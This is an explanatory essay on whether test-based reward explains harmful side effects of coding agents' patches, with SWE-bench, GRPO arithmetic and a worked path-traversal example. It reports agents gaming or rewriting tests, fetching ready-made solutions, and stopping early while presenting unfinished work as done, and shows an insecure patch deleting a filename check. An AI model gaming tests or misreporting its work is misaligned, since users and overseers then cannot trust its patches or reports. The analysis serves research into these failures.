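# Collateral damage from coding agents that pass tests, and how much of it test-based reward explains

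## How tests grade and train coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads, changes and runs the code of a software project largely by itself. Developers mostly check the agent's work with tests, which are small programs that run the changed code and compare its output with the correct output. Companies and researchers use tests to score finished models, and engineers use them during training, where the test result becomes the reward from which a model learns.

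Collateral damage occurs when a code change passes its tests but makes something worse that the tests don't check. For example, the change may let an attacker in or break a feature that has no test. Researchers disagree about how much of this damage comes from rewarding models for passing tests, and the disagreement depends on details of how the grading and training work.

### From an issue to a patch

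A repository holds a software project's files and the history of their changes. Work often begins with an issue, a note in which a user reports a bug or asks for a feature. A developer responds with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the maintainers can merge or reject.

A coding agent does the developer's work by choosing a tool, reading the output and choosing again. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes how engineers trained an open agent called DeepSWE-Preview, lists that agent's four tools: one to run shell commands, one to search files, one to view and edit them, and one to declare the work finished. The agent could take up to 100 steps in its evaluation. Grading is based on the final patch, the set of line changes that turns the old code into the new.

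Suppose a web application keeps its users' files in a folder called "uploads", and a short Python function reads them. Before opening a file, the function checks that the name contains only letters and digits. A user complains that it rejects "notes.txt" because of the dot. The following patch fixes the bug. Minus signs mark removed lines, and plus signs mark added lines.

```diff
 def read_upload(name):
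-    if not name.isalnum():
+    if not name.replace(".", "").isalnum():
         raise ValueError("bad name")
     return open("uploads/" + name).read()
```

The new line ignores dots but still rejects every other unusual character. A unit test, which checks one small piece of a program, might call the function with "notes.txt" and confirm that it returns the right text. Only the new code passes this test. An older test might do the same with a file named "notes", which worked before and must still work.

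### The SWE-bench grading rule

Much of the evidence about coding agents rests on SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades patches with two kinds of test. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the tests before and after each developer's fix, and ended with 2,294 tasks. Fail-to-pass tests are those that failed before the fix and passed after it, while pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, passed both times.

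An agent's patch solves the task only if every fail-to-pass test now passes and every pass-to-pass test still does, with no partial credit. The grading script restores the repository to its state before the fix, adds the developer's tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and so does a patch the script cannot apply. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent works from the issue and the code alone and never sees the task tests.

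The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, for a fix of about 15 lines in a codebase of nearly 400,000. But *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that the script runs only the test files that the developer's own pull request touched. The tests can therefore catch broken behaviour only near the change, and only where somebody happened to write a test for it.

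Most current work uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. To create it, 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the full benchmark. By November 2026 the 18 models in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the Verified tasks.

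OpenAI has meanwhile stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI probed had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a sound fix that uses any other name fails. Flaws like this cause good patches to be rejected. The audit was unlikely to find many harmful patches that pass, which is the error involved in collateral damage, because it covered tasks that the model kept failing.

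### From a verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and an update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Code suits it well because a computer can do the scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for programming-contest problems that came from running a model's answers against predefined test cases, and the same idea carries over to whole repositories. If a task has m tests, and o_t is 1 when test t passes and 0 when it fails, the reward for a patch is

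r = o_1 × o_2 × … × o_m

which comes to 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this "a standard recipe" for training software engineering agents. It does what its users want: in their experiments it raised the share of Verified tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved on a single attempt from 26.0% to 34.6%.

A softer version of the reward is the fraction of tests that pass. Regression tests usually far outnumber the others, so an agent can get most of that reward by leaving the code unchanged. On the median SWE-bench task, an empty patch would score 51/52. Xu and colleagues found that training on the raw fraction soon collapsed.

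Both versions are test-only rewards, which depend only on whether tests pass or how many pass. A combined reward adds another measure. *BoostAPR* (2026), for example, computes its training scores from the test results minus a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, up to a cap.

Kimi-Dev, an open model with 72 billion parameters, is a well-documented example of pass-or-fail reward. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and several universities described it in September 2025. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that the reward depended solely on the final outcome of running the code. A patch earned 1 if it passed all of the task's unit tests and 0 otherwise, with nothing added for format or intermediate steps. The researchers applied RL only to the code-editing stage, since earlier training had already taught the model to find the right files, and sampled 10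 attempts at each of 1,024 problems. At first they set aside any problem that the model had failed 16 times out of 16, because it offered nothing to learn from. Some earlier work had instead rewarded patches for how closely their text matched the developer's fix. Yang and colleagues argue that running the code leaves less room for shortcuts, and they are surely right when the alternative is comparing text. It is harder to establish what the largest laboratories reward.

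A reward of 1 carries little information if every attempt earns it, so training methods compare attempts with one another. The best-known way of doing this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes G attempts at the same task, with rewards r_1 to r_G, and attempt i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

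The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With pass-or-fail rewards the formula simplifies. If a fraction p of the attempts pass, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A passing attempt then gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failing one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When two attempts out of eight pass, those values are about +1.73 and −0.58. When only one passes, they are +2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success gets a harder push than a common one. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the task teaches the model nothing. (The standard deviation is then zero too, and *OR Else* (2026) describes the small constant that keeps the computer from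 dividing by it.)

Yang and colleagues trained Kimi-Dev with the simpler algorithm used for the earlier model Kimi k1.5, which also takes the group's mean as its baseline. Together AI dropped the standard deviation from the formula, arguing that it distorts the balance between easy and hard tasks. With either change, two patches in the same group that both pass still get the same advantage, whatever else they do to the code. In the basic form of GRPO, this advantage applies to every token, or word fragment, of an attempt, so training reinforces the line that fixed the bug and a stray line three files away equally. The argument that test-only reward causes collateral damage starts from this fact.

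### Four kinds of damage

A second agent, given the complaint about "notes.txt", might delete the check altogether.

```diff
 def read_upload(name):
-    if not name.isalnum():
-        raise ValueError("bad name")
     return open("uploads/" + name).read()
```

This patch passes both tests because the function now opens "notes.txt" and still opens "notes". Its reward is 1, the same as the first patch's. But a visitor can now read a file outside "uploads" by asking for "../config/passwords", where the two dots mean "go up one folder". The first patch refuses that name because it contains slashes.

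The patch has created a security vulnerability that an attacker can exploit. Tests tend to miss such vulnerabilities because test writers choose inputs that an honest user would supply.

Damage to untested behaviour is a broader category than security holes. It covers anything the program used to do correctly but now does wrongly or not at all, and that no task test exercises. The two kinds overlap. The deleted check belongs to both, since refusing odd file names was part of what the function did. Researchers look for security holes by trying an attack or running a scanner, but to look for broken behaviour in general, they need to know what the program should do on inputs that nobody wrote down.

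Unneeded edits are changes that the task did not call for. Goel and colleagues call the tendency to make them over-editing. They note that a bug fix that needs three lines but rewrites fifty is harder to review and more likely to carry unintended changes. To find unneeded edits, they undo one block of a patch at a time and rerun the task tests. If the tests still pass, they count the block as unneeded. They rightly treat the result as an upper bound on the true excess, because a block can be useful even if no test checks it. For example, if the first agent had added a new check for hostile file names and no test used such a name, the check would have counted as unneeded.

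The last kind concerns maintainability, which is how easily people or other agents can work on the code later. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, use the term "code debt" for cases where a patch passes the current tests but is itself harder to build on, for instance because it touches more files than necessary or adds dependencies on outside software. They distinguish this from inherited test failures, where the next task starts from code that already fails earlier tests. Such failures may only mean that an earlier patch did not work, which is ordinary failure rather than collateral damage.

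In test gaming, the agent makes the tests pass without doing the task, whereas in collateral damage the requested feature works and the harm lies somewhere else. To game a test, the agent could add a line to the function that returns the expected text whenever the name is "notes.txt", or it could rewrite the test. *OmniCode* (2026) lists patches that alter tests to match a broken implementation among its agent failures. Some graders guard against this. SWE-bench restores the test files before it runs them, so an agent gains nothing by editing them, and the training reward in *ExecCritic* (2026) is 0 for any patch that makes a forbidden change to a test. Fixes that are too narrow are harder to classify. One task that OpenAI presents as a model of good design concerns a function in the algebra library SymPy that crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the new test checks that same expression.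 An agent that had never seen the test could pass it with a patch that handles little besides this one form. The patch alone may not show whether the agent was gaming the test or had misunderstood the bug. A practical check is to try the requested behaviour on inputs the tests don't cover. If it fails there, the task is not done and the case is closer to gaming. By this standard, the deleted file-name check is collateral damage, because the function now opens every dotted name the user could want, along with many files that it should not.

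## The view that rewarding passed tests causes the damage

People who train AI models often suspect that the reward is at fault. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that RL may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". He called this the more whimsical of two explanations. The other is that researchers base their training tasks on the benchmarks they want to do well on, and that the resulting skills carry over poorly to other work.

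A test-only reward could lead to collateral damage in four ways. It is unaffected by anything the tests don't check. It favours harmful patches wherever those pass more often than harmless ones. It encourages the agent to add extra code in case tests it can't see require it. And it gives no credit for the effort that careful work takes.

### Indifference

The two fixes for "notes.txt" earn the same reward, although only one exposes the password file. Cosine, which trains and sells coding models, argues in *Training Against Slop* (2026) that if passing a test suite defines success, "a wide range of low-quality solutions" will count as equally valid. Alibaba's Qwen Team likewise writes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". The team notes that when a wrong solution passes (a false positive), RL reinforces whatever that solution did.

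The general argument is older than coding agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but a room holds too many fragile things to list. Amodei and colleagues call this kind of harm a negative side effect and distinguish it from reward hacking, in which the agent finds a trick that earns the reward and defeats its purpose. Collateral damage differs from test gaming in much the same way.

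A regression test is like a penalty for breaking a particular vase, since it protects only behaviour that somebody thought to list. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. This fits software well, because somebody wrote the file-name check for a reason, and an agent that deletes lines at random will mostly delete code that people need.

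One remedy they propose is to penalise change in general. The edit-size penalty in *BoostAPR* is a crude version of this. It would not help with "notes.txt", because the safe and unsafe patches both change two lines. The safe patch removes one line and adds one, while the unsafe patch removes two.

A reward for code quality alone also ignores whether the code works. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that models trained with such a reward learn to produce empty code or comments.

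The main objection to this view is that good habits may survive even when nobody rewards them, so a reward that ignores them won't necessarily cause harm. A reward that doesn't protect the file-name check also gives the model no reason to delete it. Before RL begins, a coding model has already learned from a great deal of human code, including code that checks file names. Engineers also often keep the model close to this starting point. The original version of GRPO, for example, subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

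The reply has experimental support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of answers, reached similar accuracy only by losing older skills. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, and RL produced a smaller divergence. They attribute this to RL training the model on its own attempts, which mostly changes how often it does things it could already do. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the effect to training on the model's own attempts rather than to the KL penalty.

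These experiments are closely related to the question but don't settle it, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured changes in the model's skills on other tasks, while collateral damage occurs in the patches that earn the reward. Their benchmarks also didn't measure security holes or how easy a patch was to maintain. Still, the reply seems right about pure indifference, because if safe and unsafe patches pass equally often, training doesn't consistently push the model toward either.

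### Correlation

The reply is weaker when the harmful version of a patch passes the tests more often than the harmless one. Amodei and colleagues predict that an agent may cause major disruption if doing so gives "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". This could happen in training with GRPO, for example.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and two of the four safe attempts and three of the four unsafe ones pass. Five of the eight pass, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.775 and each failing one gets −1.291.

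| Attempts | Passing | Failing | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 safe | 2 × 0.775 | 2 × −1.291 | −1.03 |
| 4 unsafe | 3 × 0.775 | 1 × −1.291 | +1.03 |

Training makes the unsafe attempts more likely as a group and the safe ones less likely, although the reward never depends on safety. In general, if n_u unsafe attempts pass at rate p_u and n_s safe ones pass at rate p_s, out of n attempts with an overall pass rate p, the unsafe sum is

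(n_u × n_s / n) × (p_u − p_s) / √(p(1 − p))

and the safe sum is the same number with the opposite sign. When the two pass rates are equal, both sums are zero. If the safe attempts pass more often, training favours safety without anyone having asked for it.

An unsafe patch could pass more often than a safe one because a check that is slightly too strict can reject valid input in a hidden test, and deleting the check removes that risk. For example, the safe fix for "notes.txt" still rejects hyphens. If a hidden test opens "my-notes.txt", the safe patch fails and the patch that deleted the whole check passes.

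How far training pushes the model towards unsafe patches depends on what the model can learn. Shenfeld and colleagues argue, with a proof for a simplified setting, that RL tends towards whichever model solves the task with the least change from the starting model. If solving the task means always passing, that model would drop the failing patches and keep the passing ones in their old proportions. In the example, three unsafe patches pass for every two safe ones, so the unsafe share would rise from 50% to only 60%. But if the model can't tell which of its safe patches will fail, it can raise its pass rate only by dropping the check everywhere. Training will then keep pushing until nearly all its patches are unsafe, though its pass rate would still reach only 75%. Starting from human code therefore limits this mechanism only if the model can learn to write safe patches that pass.

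Whether harmful patches pass more often may depend on the kind of harm. The Qwen Team reviewed attempts by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, at the tasks in its own training data. The model solved 59.99% of them overall. Five of the seven suspicious behaviours the team examined were associated with lower success. For example, 30% of attempts fitted the code too closely to the tests the agent could see, and only 51.62% of these succeeded. The agent fetched a ready-made solution from elsewhere in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those succeeded.

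These behaviours are mostly forms of test gaming, but the results show that how bad a behaviour looks doesn't predict whether it correlates with passing or failing. The correlations could also mislead, because the team pooled attempts from many tasks. If agents take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, shortcuts will correlate with failure even where they help agents pass. Correlations within each task would be better evidence, because those are what GRPO responds to.

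The evidence on ordinary quality faults comes from a very small sample. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, graded 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for two open-source projects. Eleven had failed the human developers' tests and four had passed. Formatting problems appeared in 73% of the failing patches and 75% of the passing ones. Documentation was missing or substandard in 89% and 75% respectively, and other faults, such as verbose or brittle code, appeared in 64% and 50%. METR saw no major differences and suggested that these faults are not strongly correlated with passing.

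A correlation near zero would mean that training neither encourages nor discourages such faults. But with four passing patches, METR could easily have missed a gap as large as the 25 points in the worked example.

### Insurance

An agent usually can't see the tests that will decide its reward, so it may add code to cover whatever they might contain. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained on X that models have become "mortally terrified of exceptions", and blamed whatever the labs do during RL. An exception is an error that stops a program unless other code catches it. One user replied that recent models insert fake values so that a function never fails.

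In the running example, an agent might add this fallback to the safe patch:

```diff
-    return open("uploads/" + name).read()
+    try:
+        return open("uploads/" + name).read()
+    except OSError:
+        return ""
```

Both tests still pass. But if a file is missing, the function now returns empty text, and a backup program that calls it will save an empty file without warning.

METR gives an example of unneeded checks from a task in the JavaScript library stdlib, which asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emojis. The human developer's version has no type checks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version begins with three checks that raise an error if an input has the wrong type. The developer's tests use only inputs of the right type, so the checks don't affect whether the code passes.

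Insurance is a case of correlation in which the harmful part is something the agent adds. It can therefore explain the damage only if the extra code helps pass tests more often than it makes them fail. A hidden test might require an error when a file is missing, in which case adding a fallback would make otherwise passing code fail. Adding more code also increases the chance of breaking a regression test.

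Suppose a fallback makes two attempts in a hundred pass that would have failed, and one fail that would have passed, raising the pass rate by one percentage point. If four of the eight attempts in a group contain the fallback and about 60% of attempts pass, the formula gives a push of about 0.04 per group, one twenty-fifth of the push in the worked example. Luck typically moves each group's sum by about 1.5 in either direction. Over many groups, the pushes from luck tend to cancel and the fallback's push accumulates, but it takes about 1,400 groups to match the typical effect of luck. A tiny advantage can therefore shape a model's habits in a long training run but have almost no effect in a short one.

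Another of Karpathy's remarks suggests a cause other than the reward. In an interview reproduced in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he calls models "way too over-defensive" and says that they "keep trying to make a production code base" out of his own, simpler project. Code for large commercial systems contains many defensive checks, and a model could have picked up the habit of adding them there before RL began. Defensive code alone can't show whether the habit came from RL or from earlier training, so one would have to compare the same model before and after RL.

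### Effort

Before changing a function, a careful developer checks what else calls it and whether the project already has code for the task. These checks take an agent extra steps and text, and a reward based only on tests gives it nothing extra for them. Cosine gives the example of an agent that copies a function instead of importing it. Copying is the easiest way to pass the tests, but it leaves people with two versions to maintain.

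In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu reports similar behavior in coding agents during RL training. The agents reasoned about which tests the grader would probably run, wrote a few easy tests of their own, and stopped as soon as those passed. Fu describes this as doing "just enough to be judged as passing" and distinguishes it from reward hacking because the agents exploited no loophole. He says the cause is still unclear. Many of his cases are not collateral damage, because the agent never met the actual requirement.

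Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stopping early on large tasks and presenting the result as finished. In one case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. It added new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. Redwood Research attributes the pattern mainly to "poor RL incentives based on how grading is done on hard-to-check tasks". It expects much less of this behavior when a user works closely with the model on ordinary programming, the setting most coding benchmarks imitate. The diagnosis comes largely from one person's experience with the models.

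Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the argument a mathematical form. They borrow it from a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's model an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The user gives dimension i a weight w_i, and the evaluation gives the dimensions it covers a weight r_i. The agent behaves as if the weights were

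λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a dimension the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)w_i for a dimension it omits

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour in place of the user's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an omitted dimension than the user would want, and usually puts in less.

Suppose the user gives function and safety a weight of 1 each, while the evaluation covers only function, also with a weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for function and 0.5 for safety. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of those weights. It spends 80% on function and 20% on safety, where the user would want 50% on each.

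Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking, which they define broadly enough to include this neglect, is a structural result and "not a correctable bug". That is too strong for coding agents. The proof shows that some neglect must occur when λ is above zero, but the amount depends on λ, which they do not measure for any coding agent. The budget can also grow, because RL often teaches models to work for longer. An agent that triples its effort and spends 20% of it on safety puts more effort into safety than it would with an even split of the original budget.

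This mechanism also works only if extra effort tends to lower the agent's reward. If an agent can take unlimited steps and only the final patch counts, care has no effect on the reward. Redwood Research suggests that effort might lower the reward through a penalty for long answers, or through the risk that an attempt runs out of room and fails before it is finished. Care may also make up for this loss, because an agent that reads the surrounding code is less likely to break a regression test. Of the four mechanisms, this one depends most on training details that companies rarely publish.

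### What the theory of omitted goals requires

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a well-known theorem about optimising a measure that leaves out things people value. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A "robot" changes the world to increase a proxy, a stand-in objective that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). Every attribute has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

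The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could slightly lower an omitted attribute that was above its minimum, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score, so the state would not be final.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any chosen level. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. In the paper's example, a website optimises its recommendations for advertising revenue and engagement but ignores diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

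Some of the assumptions fit code well. An omitted attribute can certainly fall very low, since one deleted check may expose every user's files. Others fit badly:

- The proxy must keep rising as its attributes improve. A pass-or-fail reward stops at 1, and once a patch passes, making it less safe gains nothing. The model's average pass rate is a better match, because it can keep rising until every attempt passes.
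- Attributes must compete for resources. The safe fix for "notes.txt" passes both tests and keeps the protection, so there is no trade-off there. One appears only if a check gets in the way of a test or if care uses up steps the agent needs.
- The robot must optimise until it reaches the best possible score. Real training stops much earlier.
- The robot must have no connection to the person's wishes apart from the proxy. A model that learned to program from human code starts with many of its users' standards.

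The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much damage today's training does. It describes what unlimited optimisation would eventually produce if every gain in passing tests made something else worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that optimising an incomplete proxy helps for a while if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources needed to improve them, and the AI doesn't needlessly reduce the others. When models could solve hardly any SWE-bench tasks, working code was plainly what users lacked most, and rewarding passed tests made sense. Now that the best models solve most SWE-bench Verified tasks, another point of pass rate may be worth less to users than safer or simpler code. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the proxy as priorities shift, or preventing the AI from altering anything the proxy omits.

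## The views that blame weak models, inherited habits or unstated requirements

An agent might delete the file-name check for reasons unrelated to its training reward. It may not know that "../" lets a visitor leave the uploads folder, or it may have learned from human code that lacks such checks. It may take the complaint literally and conclude that nobody wants the check. Or it may try several patches and keep whichever passes the tests, which even a program with no training could do.

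### Weak models

A patch can cause harm because of code the agent never read. Suppose another file in the web application takes names directly from web addresses and passes them to the upload function, and only that file shows that strangers choose the names. To an agent that reads only the function, the check seems too strict and annoys the user, so deleting it looks like a good fix. In a repository of several hundred thousand lines, every agent has to guess which files matter, and weaker agents guess wrong more often.

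*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) traced how five agents worked on SWE-bench Verified and found weakness of this kind. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They often failed to pick out the regression tests relevant to their change, so they could break something and get no warning. Most also relied on simple shell scripts with little support for debugging.

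Code that passes its tests is also more likely to be wrong when a weaker model wrote it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short Python functions many times over, then ran a much larger set of tests on the solutions that passed the original ones. Across several model families, weaker models' passing solutions failed the larger set more often. One task asked for a function that keeps only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained no decimals. Wrong solutions also broke the prompt's naming and layout rules more often than correct ones.

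These are mostly mistakes in the requested feature, so they support the weakness view only by analogy. A model that overlooks decimals will probably also overlook a caller elsewhere in the code, but Stroebl and colleagues did not test that. The same limit applies to *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), which classifies the errors language models make when repairing programs. Patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug account for 16.38% of those errors. In one example, a program failed on the call createCopy(0, -1), and Claude wrote a narrow rule that may avoid this failure but does not make copying work as intended.

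An agent may miss the caller because it is weak, or because it makes too little effort, which a test-only reward might encourage. The agent's log can help to distinguish these causes. A weak agent searches for callers and misses one, or finds it and doesn't see why it matters, while an agent that has learned to stop early never searches. If a model can explain the "../" trick when asked, it has the knowledge, though it may still fail to use it during a long task.

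### Inherited habits

The first version of GitHub Copilot, from 2021, wrote a lot of insecure code, and test-based reward probably didn't cause this. Copilot suggested the next lines as a programmer typed, using a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. It produced the most likely continuation of the preceding code, which isn't necessarily the best one.

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave Copilot 89 partly written programs. They designed each one so that a naive completion could contain a known type of security weakness, then checked the results with GitHub's code scanner or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. The main part of the study covered 18 of the most dangerous types of weakness, and 477 of its 1,084 programs (44%) were vulnerable. The "notes.txt" hole belongs to a type called path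 traversal, which appeared in 29 of 48 programs, including the top suggestion in all three scenarios.

Pearce and colleagues suggest that Copilot reproduced flaws in proportion to how often they appear in public code. For example, it often suggested storing passwords with MD5, a method that programmers once considered safe and old code still uses. They knew of no study that measured how common such flaws were in the training code, so this part of their explanation was conjecture.

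Their better evidence comes from changing the code around the task. Copilot had to write a function that removes an email address from a database, and the risk was SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in the input. With the original surrounding code, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. That fell to 0 of 18 when the researchers placed a safe database function above the task, and rose to 17 of 18 when they placed a vulnerable one there. Coding agents nearly always work inside existing projects, so an agent with the same tendency would spread whatever coding habits it found there.

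Every scenario invited a mistake, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how often vulnerable code appears in ordinary work. Pearce and colleagues also didn't check whether the programs worked. Some of the vulnerable ones would have failed any test, so they aren't collateral damage. The study has no developer baseline (human work graded by the same method) because human programmers weren't asked to complete the same programs. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of later work, reports that newer versions improved but still generated insecure code.

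Inheritance is a weaker explanation for faults that are rare in human work. If agents rewrite fifty lines where developers change three, they didn't learn the habit from developers' patches. They might still have learned it from other material, since a model trained mostly on whole files may be better at writing a new file than at making a small change to an old one.

### Unstated requirements

The person who filed the complaint about "notes.txt" asked only for the file to open, and didn't mention attackers or request a short patch. If the program runs only on its owner's computer, the check may protect nobody, and deleting it is a sensible simplification. An agent that can't ask questions has to pick one reading of the issue, and its choice can be reasonable even if the maintainers dislike the result.

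Patch size raises the same problem. Ceka and colleagues describe a bug in the astronomy library Astropy that the developer fixed in 7 lines. An agent's patch took 53 lines, with layers of fallback logic and extra checks. Most maintainers would prefer the short version, but a request to fix a bug doesn't set a limit on length.

Graders also have to decide what counts as correct when the requirements don't say. Stroebl and colleagues found that some solutions failed the larger test set because they raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list, a case the task description had left open. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 39 works relevant to how researchers judge patches. They point out that two patches can treat unspecified inputs differently and both be acceptable. Some of what researchers count as damage may therefore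 be a disagreement about what the program should do.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) goes further, arguing that patches that pass the tests but miss the intent are a structural consequence of lacking a full specification. This is right in the sense that no ordinary test suite can guarantee a correct patch. But it gives no reason to expect any particular rate of bad patches, and a careful agent could keep the rate low.

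The case is convincing for size and style, on which reasonable people differ, but much weaker for security holes and broken features. An agent should keep strangers out of the password file without being asked, and a developer who deleted the check could hardly defend it by saying that the issue hadn't mentioned attackers. A fair test would give developers and the agent the same text and grade them the same way. Even then, a project's own developers would usually have an advantage, because they know things that the issue leaves out.

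### Selection while working

Many agents run tests and revise the patch until the tests pass. This optimises the patch against the tests during the task, however the model was trained. People often confuse the effect with that of test-based reward, since both favour patches that pass. Unlike training on a reward, this process changes only which patch the agent submits and leaves the model unchanged.

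Automated repair programs were selecting code by its test results long before coding agents existed. GenProg, a well-known example, has no language model and involves no training. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It uses the failing tests to identify lines that are probably at fault, then deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program. It favours the variants that pass more tests, and mutates and recombines them until one passes every test or time runs out.

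In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran GenProg and a similar repair tool on 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, all from students' homework. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, so one could guide the repair and the other could measure the result. The median GenProg patch passed all of the guiding tests but only 75% of the others. Researchers call this test overfitting. They had identified it before the rise of large language models, as Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues note in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025).

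One student's function was supposed to return the middle of three numbers, but for some inputs it returned nothing. GenProg produced a patch that returns the third of three different numbers whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the tests used to guide GenProg had inputs of that kind.

| Input | Right answer | Before the patch | After the patch | Among the guiding tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
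| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | nothing | 1 | Yes |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | nothing | 6 | No |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | No |

The patch fixed the reported fault but broke two cases that used to work. No training reward contributed to this collateral damage.

GenProg trims unnecessary edits from its finished patches, but Smith and colleagues found that the trimmed patches overfitted as much as the untrimmed ones, so a small patch is not necessarily safe. The students' own final programs also overfitted, with no statistically significant difference from the tools' patches. The students' grades were proportional to the number of tests their programs passed, so they too were rewarded only for passing tests.

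On larger programs, the search mostly produced patches that deleted functionality. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined GenProg's published patches. Earlier work had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 defects, but they found correct patches for only 2. Of the 110 patches that did pass their tests, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Some removed critical checks or opened new security holes, much like the unsafe fix for "notes.txt". Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove or disable code. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18.

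Faulty test scripts also account for many of GenProg's false successes. Some scripts checked only that the program ended without an error code, and for 37 of the 55 defects, none of the published patches gave the right output even on the tests supplied. The faulty scripts don't explain the deletions, because the count of 104 includes only patches that really passed.

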